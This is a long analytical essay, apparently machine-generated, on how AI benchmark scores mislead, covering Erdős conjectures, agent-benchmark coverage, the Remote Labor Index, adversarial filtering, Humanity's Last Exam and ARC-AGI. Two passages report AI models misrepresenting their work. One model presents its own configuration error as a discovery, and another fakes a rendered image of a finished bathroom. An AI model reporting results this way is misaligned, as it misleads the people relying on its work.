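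First Proof can include only questions that a person has already answered, and in the third round the answer could be no longer than 12 pages. Many questions in mathematicians' daily work are probably like this, but famous open problems are not. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that First Proof's questions have become too easy for the best systems.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 in computing and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked the result. The models had no internet access, only a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Nobody knew a solution to any of the conjectures in August 2026, so the models could not have memorised one.

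A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite networks, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, solved nothing, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Fable 5.

Two successes against none are weak evidence that one model is better than another. If GPT-6 Astra and another model were equally good and had two successes between them, both would be GPT-6 Astra's about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's repeat runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same problems are much stronger evidence than the scores. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. An equally good model would almost certainly have solved both on its first try, but the other four models failed on both.

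The score also depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software charged it at a cheaper model's rates, and unsuccessful attempts ran until they had cost $545 to $572 at the real prices. In the extra time, the model disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sums by showing that the fraction of 2^n can be as small as one likes. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because its real cost, $405, was over the limit. With a limit of $410, they would have reported 3 of 68, or 4.4%.

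They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across everything they tried, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

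The model's chance of success varies widely between problems, so a score of 3% does not mean a 3% chance on each. It can solve two of them almost every time and another three some of the time. It failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the others, with two to five attempts at each. It may still be able to solve some of those 56, since a model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

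All these attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Some of that went on solving the same problems again, so a more efficient search would have cost less. Still, no successful attempt cost more than $1,384, so anyone who heard only about the successes would underestimate the cost per conjecture by a factor of at least thirty. For the main run, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open problem.

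### What was left in August 2026

Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open in August 2026, so the 3% success rate excludes problems AI had already solved. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that these included three to five Erdős problems of the same standard as the 68 on his list. Adding them to the list as successes would raise AI's record from 3% to between 7% (5 of 71) and 10% (7 of 73). Different systems solved the earlier problems after an unknown number of attempts, so the higher figures aren't a score for any one model, but they show that removing a handful of solved problems can cut a low success rate by more than half.

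The same selection makes the four scores of zero less surprising. People had been running AI models on the website's open problems for months before Bloom made his choice. Those models had already solved most of the problems they could solve easily, so there were few left that a model of similar ability was likely to solve.

Bloom also tried to pick difficult problems, requiring that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He had previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved there were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. One exception was the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Bloom calls such results a watershed. A random sample of the 652 open problems would have included more obscure problems, and GPT-6 Astra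 might well have done better on it.

The list also reflects the tastes of Bloom and Erdős. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom acknowledges that one new idea could in principle settle all seven, though he would find that very surprising.

The Lean requirement excludes any problem whose statement needs concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean, which rules out parts of modern mathematics altogether. It can also turn a correct argument into a failure, because a model must spend part of its $300 on writing the proof in a form that the computer accepts. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove from first principles a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

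An alternative is to use problems whose answer is a concrete object that a computer can test, such as a network with some rare property. Epoch AI did this in an earlier benchmark of 50 open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this choice biases the kinds of mathematics in the benchmark, because many important questions require a proof of a general statement instead. Some of the problems may also be impossible because the object does not exist, which Epoch AI estimates is true of 10 to 40% of the list.

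GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 3% here and 70% in First Proof. Part of the gap comes from the test conditions, since First Proof accepted proofs in ordinary language, but the choice of problems probably explains more of it. A success rate for "research mathematics" would depend on the mix of problems. If nine in ten were like First Proof's and one in ten were like Bloom's, the combined rate would be 63%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 10%.

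Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. This total, a quarter of the list, pools the work of everyone who tried, with no limit on money or attempts, so it can't be read as a newer model's score. But within two months of the benchmark's publication, the 3% figure was badly out of date as a measure of how many of these problems AI could solve.

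### The results of autumn 2026

AI companies obtained the year's most spectacular results on problems they chose themselves. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the computing cost millions of dollars.

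On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, a release nicknamed the "Mathpocalypse" (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). One of the papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous question about prime numbers, which states that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that no one had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width, and that a complete Lean proof confirms the result.

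AI can therefore solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and the low scores on FrontierMath Erdős are no reason to doubt it.

These successes do not show how often AI succeeds at such problems. Estimating that rate for problems like Navier–Stokes would require knowing how many problems of similar standing received similar resources without a result. The results of $300 attempts also do not predict what happens when a company spends millions of dollars on one question.

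The October release comes closer to giving a rate, because OpenAI published a rough denominator. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives it as about 4,000 problems attempted. The success rate then depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result on the problem | 372 | 9% |
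| A full solution, according to OpenAI | 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

The last two numbers come from percentages that Leech and colleagues reported four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at this level. A result without a Lean proof may still be correct. OpenAI also planned to add more Lean proofs, so the 4% was bound to rise.

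These rates apply to the 4,000 problems OpenAI selected, and a different selection could have produced much higher or lower rates. The amount of effort varied too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, but that average covers only the published results. If the model spent as long on each failure, the total comes to about 32 hours per published result and 51 per full solution. Leech and colleagues say the Riemann paper did not come from the standard procedure, and they suspect it took far more than three hours.

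The year's figures were 1 to 2% in January, 2.5% in May, 3% in August and 9% in October. We can infer little from them about the speed of improvement, because each comes from a different list and the August list was deliberately much harder than the earlier ones. Comparisons within one project are safer. GPT-6 Astra had some success on Bloom's 68 conjectures, while OpenAI's two older models had none. Between First Proof's second and third rounds, OpenAI's entry rose from five correct answers to seven while its cost fell from $117 to $36, though the ten questions were new each time.

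## Which kinds of work get benchmarks

An AI's success rate at "work" depends on the mix of tasks tested, just as its success rate at "research mathematics" does. Programming dominates the benchmarks that developers use for AI agents. Law and management barely appear, although people in those fields also do most of their work on computers.

### From benchmark tasks to occupations

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. They matched the tasks to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in 1,016 occupations. They included benchmarks that required the AI system to act over several steps in an environment such as a web browser and that had at least some tasks resembling real work.

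Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, a language model, to match tasks with all relevant entries in a list of 23 job families (such as legal work or sales) and a list of 41 activities that occur in many jobs (such as getting information). To save money, they ran it on only 10,288 of the tasks, with at most 860 from any one benchmark.

Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, account for about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the 10,288 sampled. The sampling therefore makes the results closer to an average over benchmarks than to a count of all tasks. That is probably the better measure, because the largest benchmarks contain thousands of nearly identical tasks.

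The computing and mathematics family has by far the most benchmark tasks, mainly in programming, but only 7.6% of American employment. Three other families do most of their work on computers and have hardly any tasks:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

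Benchmarks are spread just as unevenly across work activities. Most of the testing covers getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although nearly every job does.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). Coverage of activities is higher because the same activity occurs in many jobs, so benchmarks from a narrow range of jobs can still cover most activities.

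### How reliable the mapping is

Roughly one in ten of GPT-5's matches is doubtful, judging by a manual check that Wang and colleagues describe in two different ways. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 random examples, and agreement was about 91% for job families and 89% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time.

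That is accurate enough to show that programming dominates, but not to measure the smallest shares precisely. The percentages are out of 19,179 examples, presumably because a task counts once for each family it matches. Legal work's 0.3% is about 60 examples, while a tenth of the total is about 1,900. If a few per cent of the doubtful matches were legal work, the legal share would double.

Some tasks have no single right category. Building a music recommendation system could count as media work, because of its subject, or as computing, because someone has to program it. If such tasks are counted only as computing, other fields seem to have fewer benchmark tasks than they do.

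The figures for digital work are also rough. A language model labelled each of an occupation's duties "digital" or "physical", but neither label fits some duties, such as a manager's calming an angry employee. The 88% for management may therefore include a lot of talking to people.

The study also leaves out tests that an AI system can answer in a single step, such as questions about a contract. Wang and colleagues say many of the neglected fields already have plenty of these. So law has few tests in which an agent does a whole piece of legal work, but AI may already have been tested on many legal questions. They found only two suitable robotics benchmarks for physical work, because most of the others test movements, such as grasping and pushing, that match no occupation.

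### Why programming attracts so many tests

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Programming tasks come with clear written instructions, and a computer can easily check the results. Both traits also make the tasks attractive for training. Managers often have ambiguous goals, and it can take years to learn whether a decision was right.

This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test it, and others would fit the same figures. Benchmark builders are usually programmers themselves. Programmers also publish a great deal of their work, including mistakes, while law firms and managers keep most of theirs confidential. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If confidentiality is the main obstacle in law, better automatic marking would achieve little, but it would help a lot if a few firms released old files with the names removed.

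### Reweighting by employment

Employment figures provide the weights for reweighting these benchmarks. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of software tasks and 30% of all other tasks. If 70% of the benchmark tasks are software, its average is:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

If software instead counts for 7.6%, its share of employment (treating computing and mathematics as all software), the average is:

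0.076 × 80% + 0.924 × 30% ≈ 34%

If the two success rates are right, the 65% describes performance on the benchmark's tasks, and the 34% describes performance on the work people do.

Weighting by wages instead of employment would give well-paid programmers a larger share, but even doubling software's weight to 15.2% raises the average only to about 38%. The choice between employment and wages therefore matters much less than the choice to reweight at all.

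The 30% figure is worrying because it determines the score for 92.4% of employment but comes from only 30% of the tasks, and those tasks may be unusually simple. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by the number of distinct steps an agent took on it. Outside computing, business and office work, benchmarks had few or no tasks with more than six steps. In software, where longer tasks exist, agents' success rate fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

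A model that succeeds at 30% of short legal tasks might therefore succeed at a much smaller share of whole cases. Reweighting by job family can't correct this, because it changes the weight given to legal work without changing which legal tasks are in the benchmark.

### Work that nobody has tested

Reweighting doesn't help with work that has no benchmark. Suppose the average of 34% covers only 60% of work, and nobody has tested AI on the other 40%. If the model fails at all the untested work, its true average is 0.6 × 34%, or about 20%. If it succeeds at all of it, its true average is about 60%, and the test results are equally compatible with either figure.

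This range is always as wide as the share of work that is untested, so a million more programming tasks would not narrow it. The untested work also makes models harder to compare. A second model that averages 50% on the tested work has a range of 30% to 70%, which overlaps with the first model's range, so the second model could be worse overall.

The range narrows if we assume that the model does no better on untested work than on tested work outside software. Its true average is then at most 32%. This assumption is reasonable for work that lacks a benchmark because it is hard to check, since developers will also have had trouble training AI on it. It is less reasonable for work that seemed too dull to test, because some dull work is easy for AI.

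Testing the model on a few of the untested tasks would be better than assuming how well it does on them. A random sample of 25 tasks from the untested 40% would give its success rate on that group with a standard error of at most 10 percentage points. This would contribute at most 4 points to the standard error of the overall average. Without these tests, the overall average could lie anywhere in a range 40 points wide.

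A strong correlation between benchmark scores is not enough to predict how well models would do at work that has no benchmark. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores are highly correlated, even between different fields, but this means only that a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark tends to beat them on others. Suppose five models score between 70% and 90% on programming and between 5% and 9% on negotiating contracts, in the same order and with the same relative spacing. The correlation is perfect, but nobody could tell from the programming scores that all five models are terrible at negotiating.

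The correlation may not extend to untested fields. One explanation Epoch AI considers is that companies work on each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure that every new model improves in many fields at once. If so, a field that no company measures could easily fall behind.

### GDPval and GDPx

Some benchmark designers now start with the work people do and look for ways to test it. One example is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 220 human-written tasks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, no benchmark covered more job families (11 of 23) or activities (24 of 41) than GDPval. Even so, it leaves out more than half of the job families and averages only 20 tasks for each one it covers.

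*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should not aim for broad coverage. It criticizes choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, and names GDPval as an example. The paper argues that AI's effects are very uneven and that much work can't justify the price of the best models, so a test of those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most. Its own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

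GDPx's makers are right that a benchmark doesn't have to represent the whole economy. But they chose its fields based on their forecast of where AI will matter, so its scores can't test that forecast. If AI were unexpectedly good at government work, the scores wouldn't show it. It is also unclear whether this choice of fields makes AI look better or worse. People expect large effects where AI already does well, which should raise the scores, but the fields also include chip design, which is harder than most office work and should lower them.

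Testing several fields can reveal strengths that testing software alone would miss. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November 2026 despite doing badly at software engineering, so a ranking based only on programming would have placed it lower.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of jobs that freelancers have completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork supplied the projects, each with a brief, files and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system receives the same brief and files, and three people decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

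When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this progress comes from changes in the test setup rather than better models. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more. The July tests also used a second AI agent to criticise each piece of work and send it back for revision. These changes are sensible if the aim is to find out what AI can do, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

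The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with the client, or results that take a long time to judge. Other benchmarks also tend to avoid work that involves dealing with people or waiting for results, so the index shares some of their bias.

The developers also cut the list from 550 projects to 240, dropping those that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or below professional quality. This probably removed many projects with an unclear brief, where a freelancer would have asked the client what they wanted. In every case, the client had also already turned a vague need into a self-contained project, which is work an employee often has to do.

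If half of all freelance work met the index's conditions, a success rate of 41.3% on that half could mean anywhere from 21% to 71% on all freelance work, depending on the success rate on the other half.

The index also provides a small real example of such a range. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. It had succeeded at 35 of them, or 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have succeeded at 14.6% of all 240, and if it had succeeded at all 22, 23.8%. The final figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 projects, so it seems to have succeeded at three of the 22. The range was narrow because only 9% of the projects were missing and the developers had a complete list of them, which nobody has for the economy.

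### Why people still mark the work

Human marking makes the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but its pass rates for the new ones were two to three times the human rates.

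In one of the projects, for example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a picture of the finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and AI agents are still poor at using such software.

This somewhat supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that benchmark builders choose convenient tasks. A builder who insisted on automatic marking would have had to leave out projects like this one or accept inflated scores. GDPval has a milder version of this problem. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI's automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

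Human marking also lets the developers keep most of the projects private, because outsiders don't need the answers to run the test. Only ten are public, and Wang and colleagues' mapping of what developers test includes just nine. The mapping therefore gives little weight to one of the most realistic benchmarks, although including all 240 projects would hardly have changed the overall shares.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

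Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes testing AI on tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. When Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task.

A larger round in October tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they marked each piece of work against the requirements they would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But a score of 65% on a task is still a failure, because someone would have to find and fix the mistakes.

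A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. A model can therefore lead that index and still produce work that Epoch AI would not accept from an employee.

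The tasks come from a single organisation that studies AI, so they can't represent office work in general. Hong and colleagues also drop tasks that AI has mastered. They removed one that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. AI will therefore tend to fail every task left in the test. Those failures wouldn't show that AI can do none of the organisation's tasks, because making the chart was one of them.

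The sample is also very small. A model that could meet the standard on a fifth of Epoch AI's work would still fail 11 randomly chosen tasks in a row about 9% of the time.

Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and none of Epoch AI's tasks in the same month. Small numbers and the removal of the chart task could each explain part of this gap, but the rest probably reflects real differences between the two kinds of work. A freelance project in the index comes with everything needed to complete it, while a researcher at Epoch AI has to gather the context and decide which findings matter. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

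More realistic tests tend to include fewer tasks. Epoch AI describes Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. Running a single café can reveal problems that no written task would, but one case isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

### The case for concentrating on software

Programming may deserve more tests than its share of employment suggests. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that people use software to do tasks in many other fields, so an AI that programs well could speed up much other work. For example, Claude Code and Codex CLI, two agents built for programming, set new records on the Remote Labor Index, a test that includes jewellery design and animation. For these July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents an added tool for operating other software. Their results are only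 weak evidence that programming skill carries over, because the Center did not compare them with equally good agents built for something else.

The stronger argument against weighting tasks by employment is that it would be a poor way to prepare for AI systems that can develop better AI. The abilities of such systems might grow very quickly, and Epoch AI wants benchmarks of AI research to give early warning of this. But very few people do AI research, so a random sample of 400 tasks weighted by employment would include about 30 from computing and mathematics and probably none from AI research.

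The right weights therefore depend on the question. In the invented example, 34% is the better estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do. But if AI research were 70% software, the 65% figure would be about right for how much of that research AI can do.

This defence depends on software benchmarks capturing what AI researchers do, and the botched experiment at Epoch AI suggests that they miss an important part. GPT-6 Astra could run the experiment but didn't identify its own mistake as the cause of the result. Such judgement is hard to test. Epoch AI notes that the most important AI research happens inside companies, where outsiders see little of it, and that realistic experiments need a lot of expensive computing. Benchmarks of AI research are therefore likely to favour the parts that are cheap and easy to check.

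Even if there is a good reason to test software heavily, it doesn't justify testing other work so little. Adding 25 tasks for each of the other 22 job families would take 550 tasks, less than 1% of the number in the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected. These tasks would be expensive because experts would have to mark many of them by hand. But MacAskill wants abilities such as negotiation and policy analysis to arrive early, and these depend on dealing with people and on slow feedback. With so few tests of either, governments could not tell whether those abilities were arriving early or late.

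## Benchmarks built from what current models fail

Benchmark builders choose how hard their tasks are, as well as which field the tasks come from. Few people will pay attention to a new test if current models already get nearly full marks on it, and a test on which every model will score zero for the next ten years can't be used to measure progress in that time. Most new tests are therefore slightly too hard for current models, so AI looks weak on them however capable it has become.

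Tom Adamczewski says in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast discussion, that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would be in an extremely valuable position. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, advises builders to release a few of their harder tasks early and consider another project if models solve them. He also suggests trying a proposed task on an AI coding agent before building anything. Both practices save money, but they also keep benchmarks from including tasks that AI can already do.

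Benchmark builders often misjudge how hard their tasks will be for models. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode, an AI system has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, though it can read the documentation and run the original. He meant it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it. Burnham thinks a test is useful even if models can already pass it when it comes out, because it shows how capable they have become. He also sees value in regularly giving AI tasks that it obviously can't do, so that people notice when it suddenly can.

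### Filtering out what a model can do

Adversarial filtering means running current models on a pool of questions and keeping only those they get wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A benchmark builder keeps the 40 questions the first model fails. The first model scores 0% on these and the second still scores 60%, so the filter has created a gap between two equally good models.

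If the models share three quarters of their errors, the second model fails 30 of the 40 remaining questions and scores 25%. If they share all their errors, both score 0%. The comparison is then fair, but nobody could tell from the scores that each model can answer 60 of the original 100 questions.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four sets of language questions with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the questions that remained. Most models had scored 80–90% on one set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% on that set, where random guessing would get about a third right.

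Models did especially badly when the filter used the same underlying model as they did. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of that change was noise, because the filtered scores were so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank.

Filtering is meant to remove questions that models can answer by exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that scores on the remaining questions are therefore more accurate. But *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that a filter can also remove whole skills that the model has mastered. A low score is then weak evidence of how well the model performs on the broader ability that the test is supposed to measure.

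### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge and reasoning from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they built it:

1. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions with short answers that a computer could mark. A prize pool of $500,000 rewarded the best ones.
2. Before submission, leading models tried each question. Four models attempted questions with images, and six attempted those with text alone. Questions that required an exact answer had to defeat every model, while multiple-choice questions had to defeat all but one, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
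3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve the questions, and a second round of review selected the best. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept others private.
4. After release, the organisers paid people to find errors and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

About 19% of the 70,000 attempts passed the models' screening. Some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, so the share of distinct questions that passed would be higher.

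The filter did not push scores all the way to zero, because a model that failed a question during screening may get it right on a second try. Models outside the filter did only a little better:

| Model in the filter | Score | Model outside the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Grok 2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5% |
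| o1 | 8.0% | o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% |

A rough calculation shows that the models must have shared many errors. If six equally good models made independent errors and each answered about 25% of questions correctly, they would let 19% of questions through. A seventh, equally good model would then score about 25% on those questions. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and o3-mini scored only 13.4%. The exam was therefore hard for that whole generation of models, although the expert reviewers may also have removed some of the easier questions.

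The filter also hides a model's strengths. On text questions, o1 scored 7.4% in mathematics and 8.8% in the humanities. This doesn't mean it was about equally good at both, because o1 had to fail almost every question in either subject before the question could be included. o3-mini, which was not used in the filter, scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities.

Questions with wrong official answers also pass the filter easily, because a model that answers them correctly is counted as having failed. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 surviving questions.

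Reviewers would catch some of these, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if that took more than five minutes. In an audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public exam's answers, and with about 18% in a group of biology, chemistry and health questions. The research organisation FutureHouse had judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Experts can dispute a correct answer, but if all 15.4% were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

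### ARC-AGI

The puzzles in the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are all meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. They cover only one cell of Narayanan's grid, so they can't show how AI compares with people on tasks in general. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the series, says this design sets the series apart from benchmarks that test specialised knowledge or superhuman skill.

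In the first two versions, the player sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each new version brought scores back down:

| Version | Released | Early top score | GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
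| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% (adapted setup) |

Anyone who looked only at the newest version would have thought AI was bad at such puzzles in 2020, in 2025 and again in early 2026. Other benchmark builders also replace or extend their tests as scores rise. Artificial Analysis says in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that it is adding harder tasks to its robotics test, on which GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 79.

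When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and leading AI 0.26%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that ten members of the public tried each game, and that ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. The 100% therefore means that every game was completed by some of the people who tried it, and an average person would score lower. A game that each tester had only a 20% chance of completing would have a 62% chance of passing this rule. Many games were easier than that, and six or more people completed each of them.

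The AI score depends on how many moves a model makes as well as which levels it completes. For each completed level, the scoring rule divides a typical successful player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as that player gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The test stops there, so any completed level earns at least about 4% of its value. A score of 0.5% therefore means that the model completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. The models of March 2026 were bad at these games, but 0.5% isn't the share of levels they could complete.

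Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup in mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

Both Astra models scored much higher on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, with GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that these features also raised an earlier model's score.

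ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special setups. A setup that researchers designed around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. But OpenAI's memory features contain no hints about the games, so the adapted score is the better guide to what the model can do. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize now reports both.

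### How much of the rise filtering can explain

In early 2025, o1 had the highest score on the full Humanity's Last Exam, at 8%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text questions alone. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

Filtering makes such a rise look bigger. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a later model answers 90 correctly, including 30 of the 40 that the first model failed. On the full set, the score rises from 60% to 90%. On the filtered set, it rises from 0% to 75%. The same 30 questions account for both increases.

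Filtering can also make scores rise without any improvement in ability, because a new model may make different errors from the models used for filtering. On Humanity's Last Exam, this effect seems to have been small. The best early model not used for filtering scored 13.4%, and some of its lead over the models that were used was probably real. Even if filtering explained that whole score, Claude Fable 5.2 scored another 61 points higher. Filtering doesn't explain those points, because the questions were chosen before Claude Fable 5.2 existed and it still had to answer them correctly.

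Some of those 61 points may have other causes. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, while the models of early 2025 worked from the question alone. The 2,500 questions are also public, so developers may have trained on some of them, deliberately or by accident.

ARC-AGI-3's initial scores were also low partly because its designers looked for something AI was bad at. But that choice can't explain how later models completed the games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer moves than the typical successful player.

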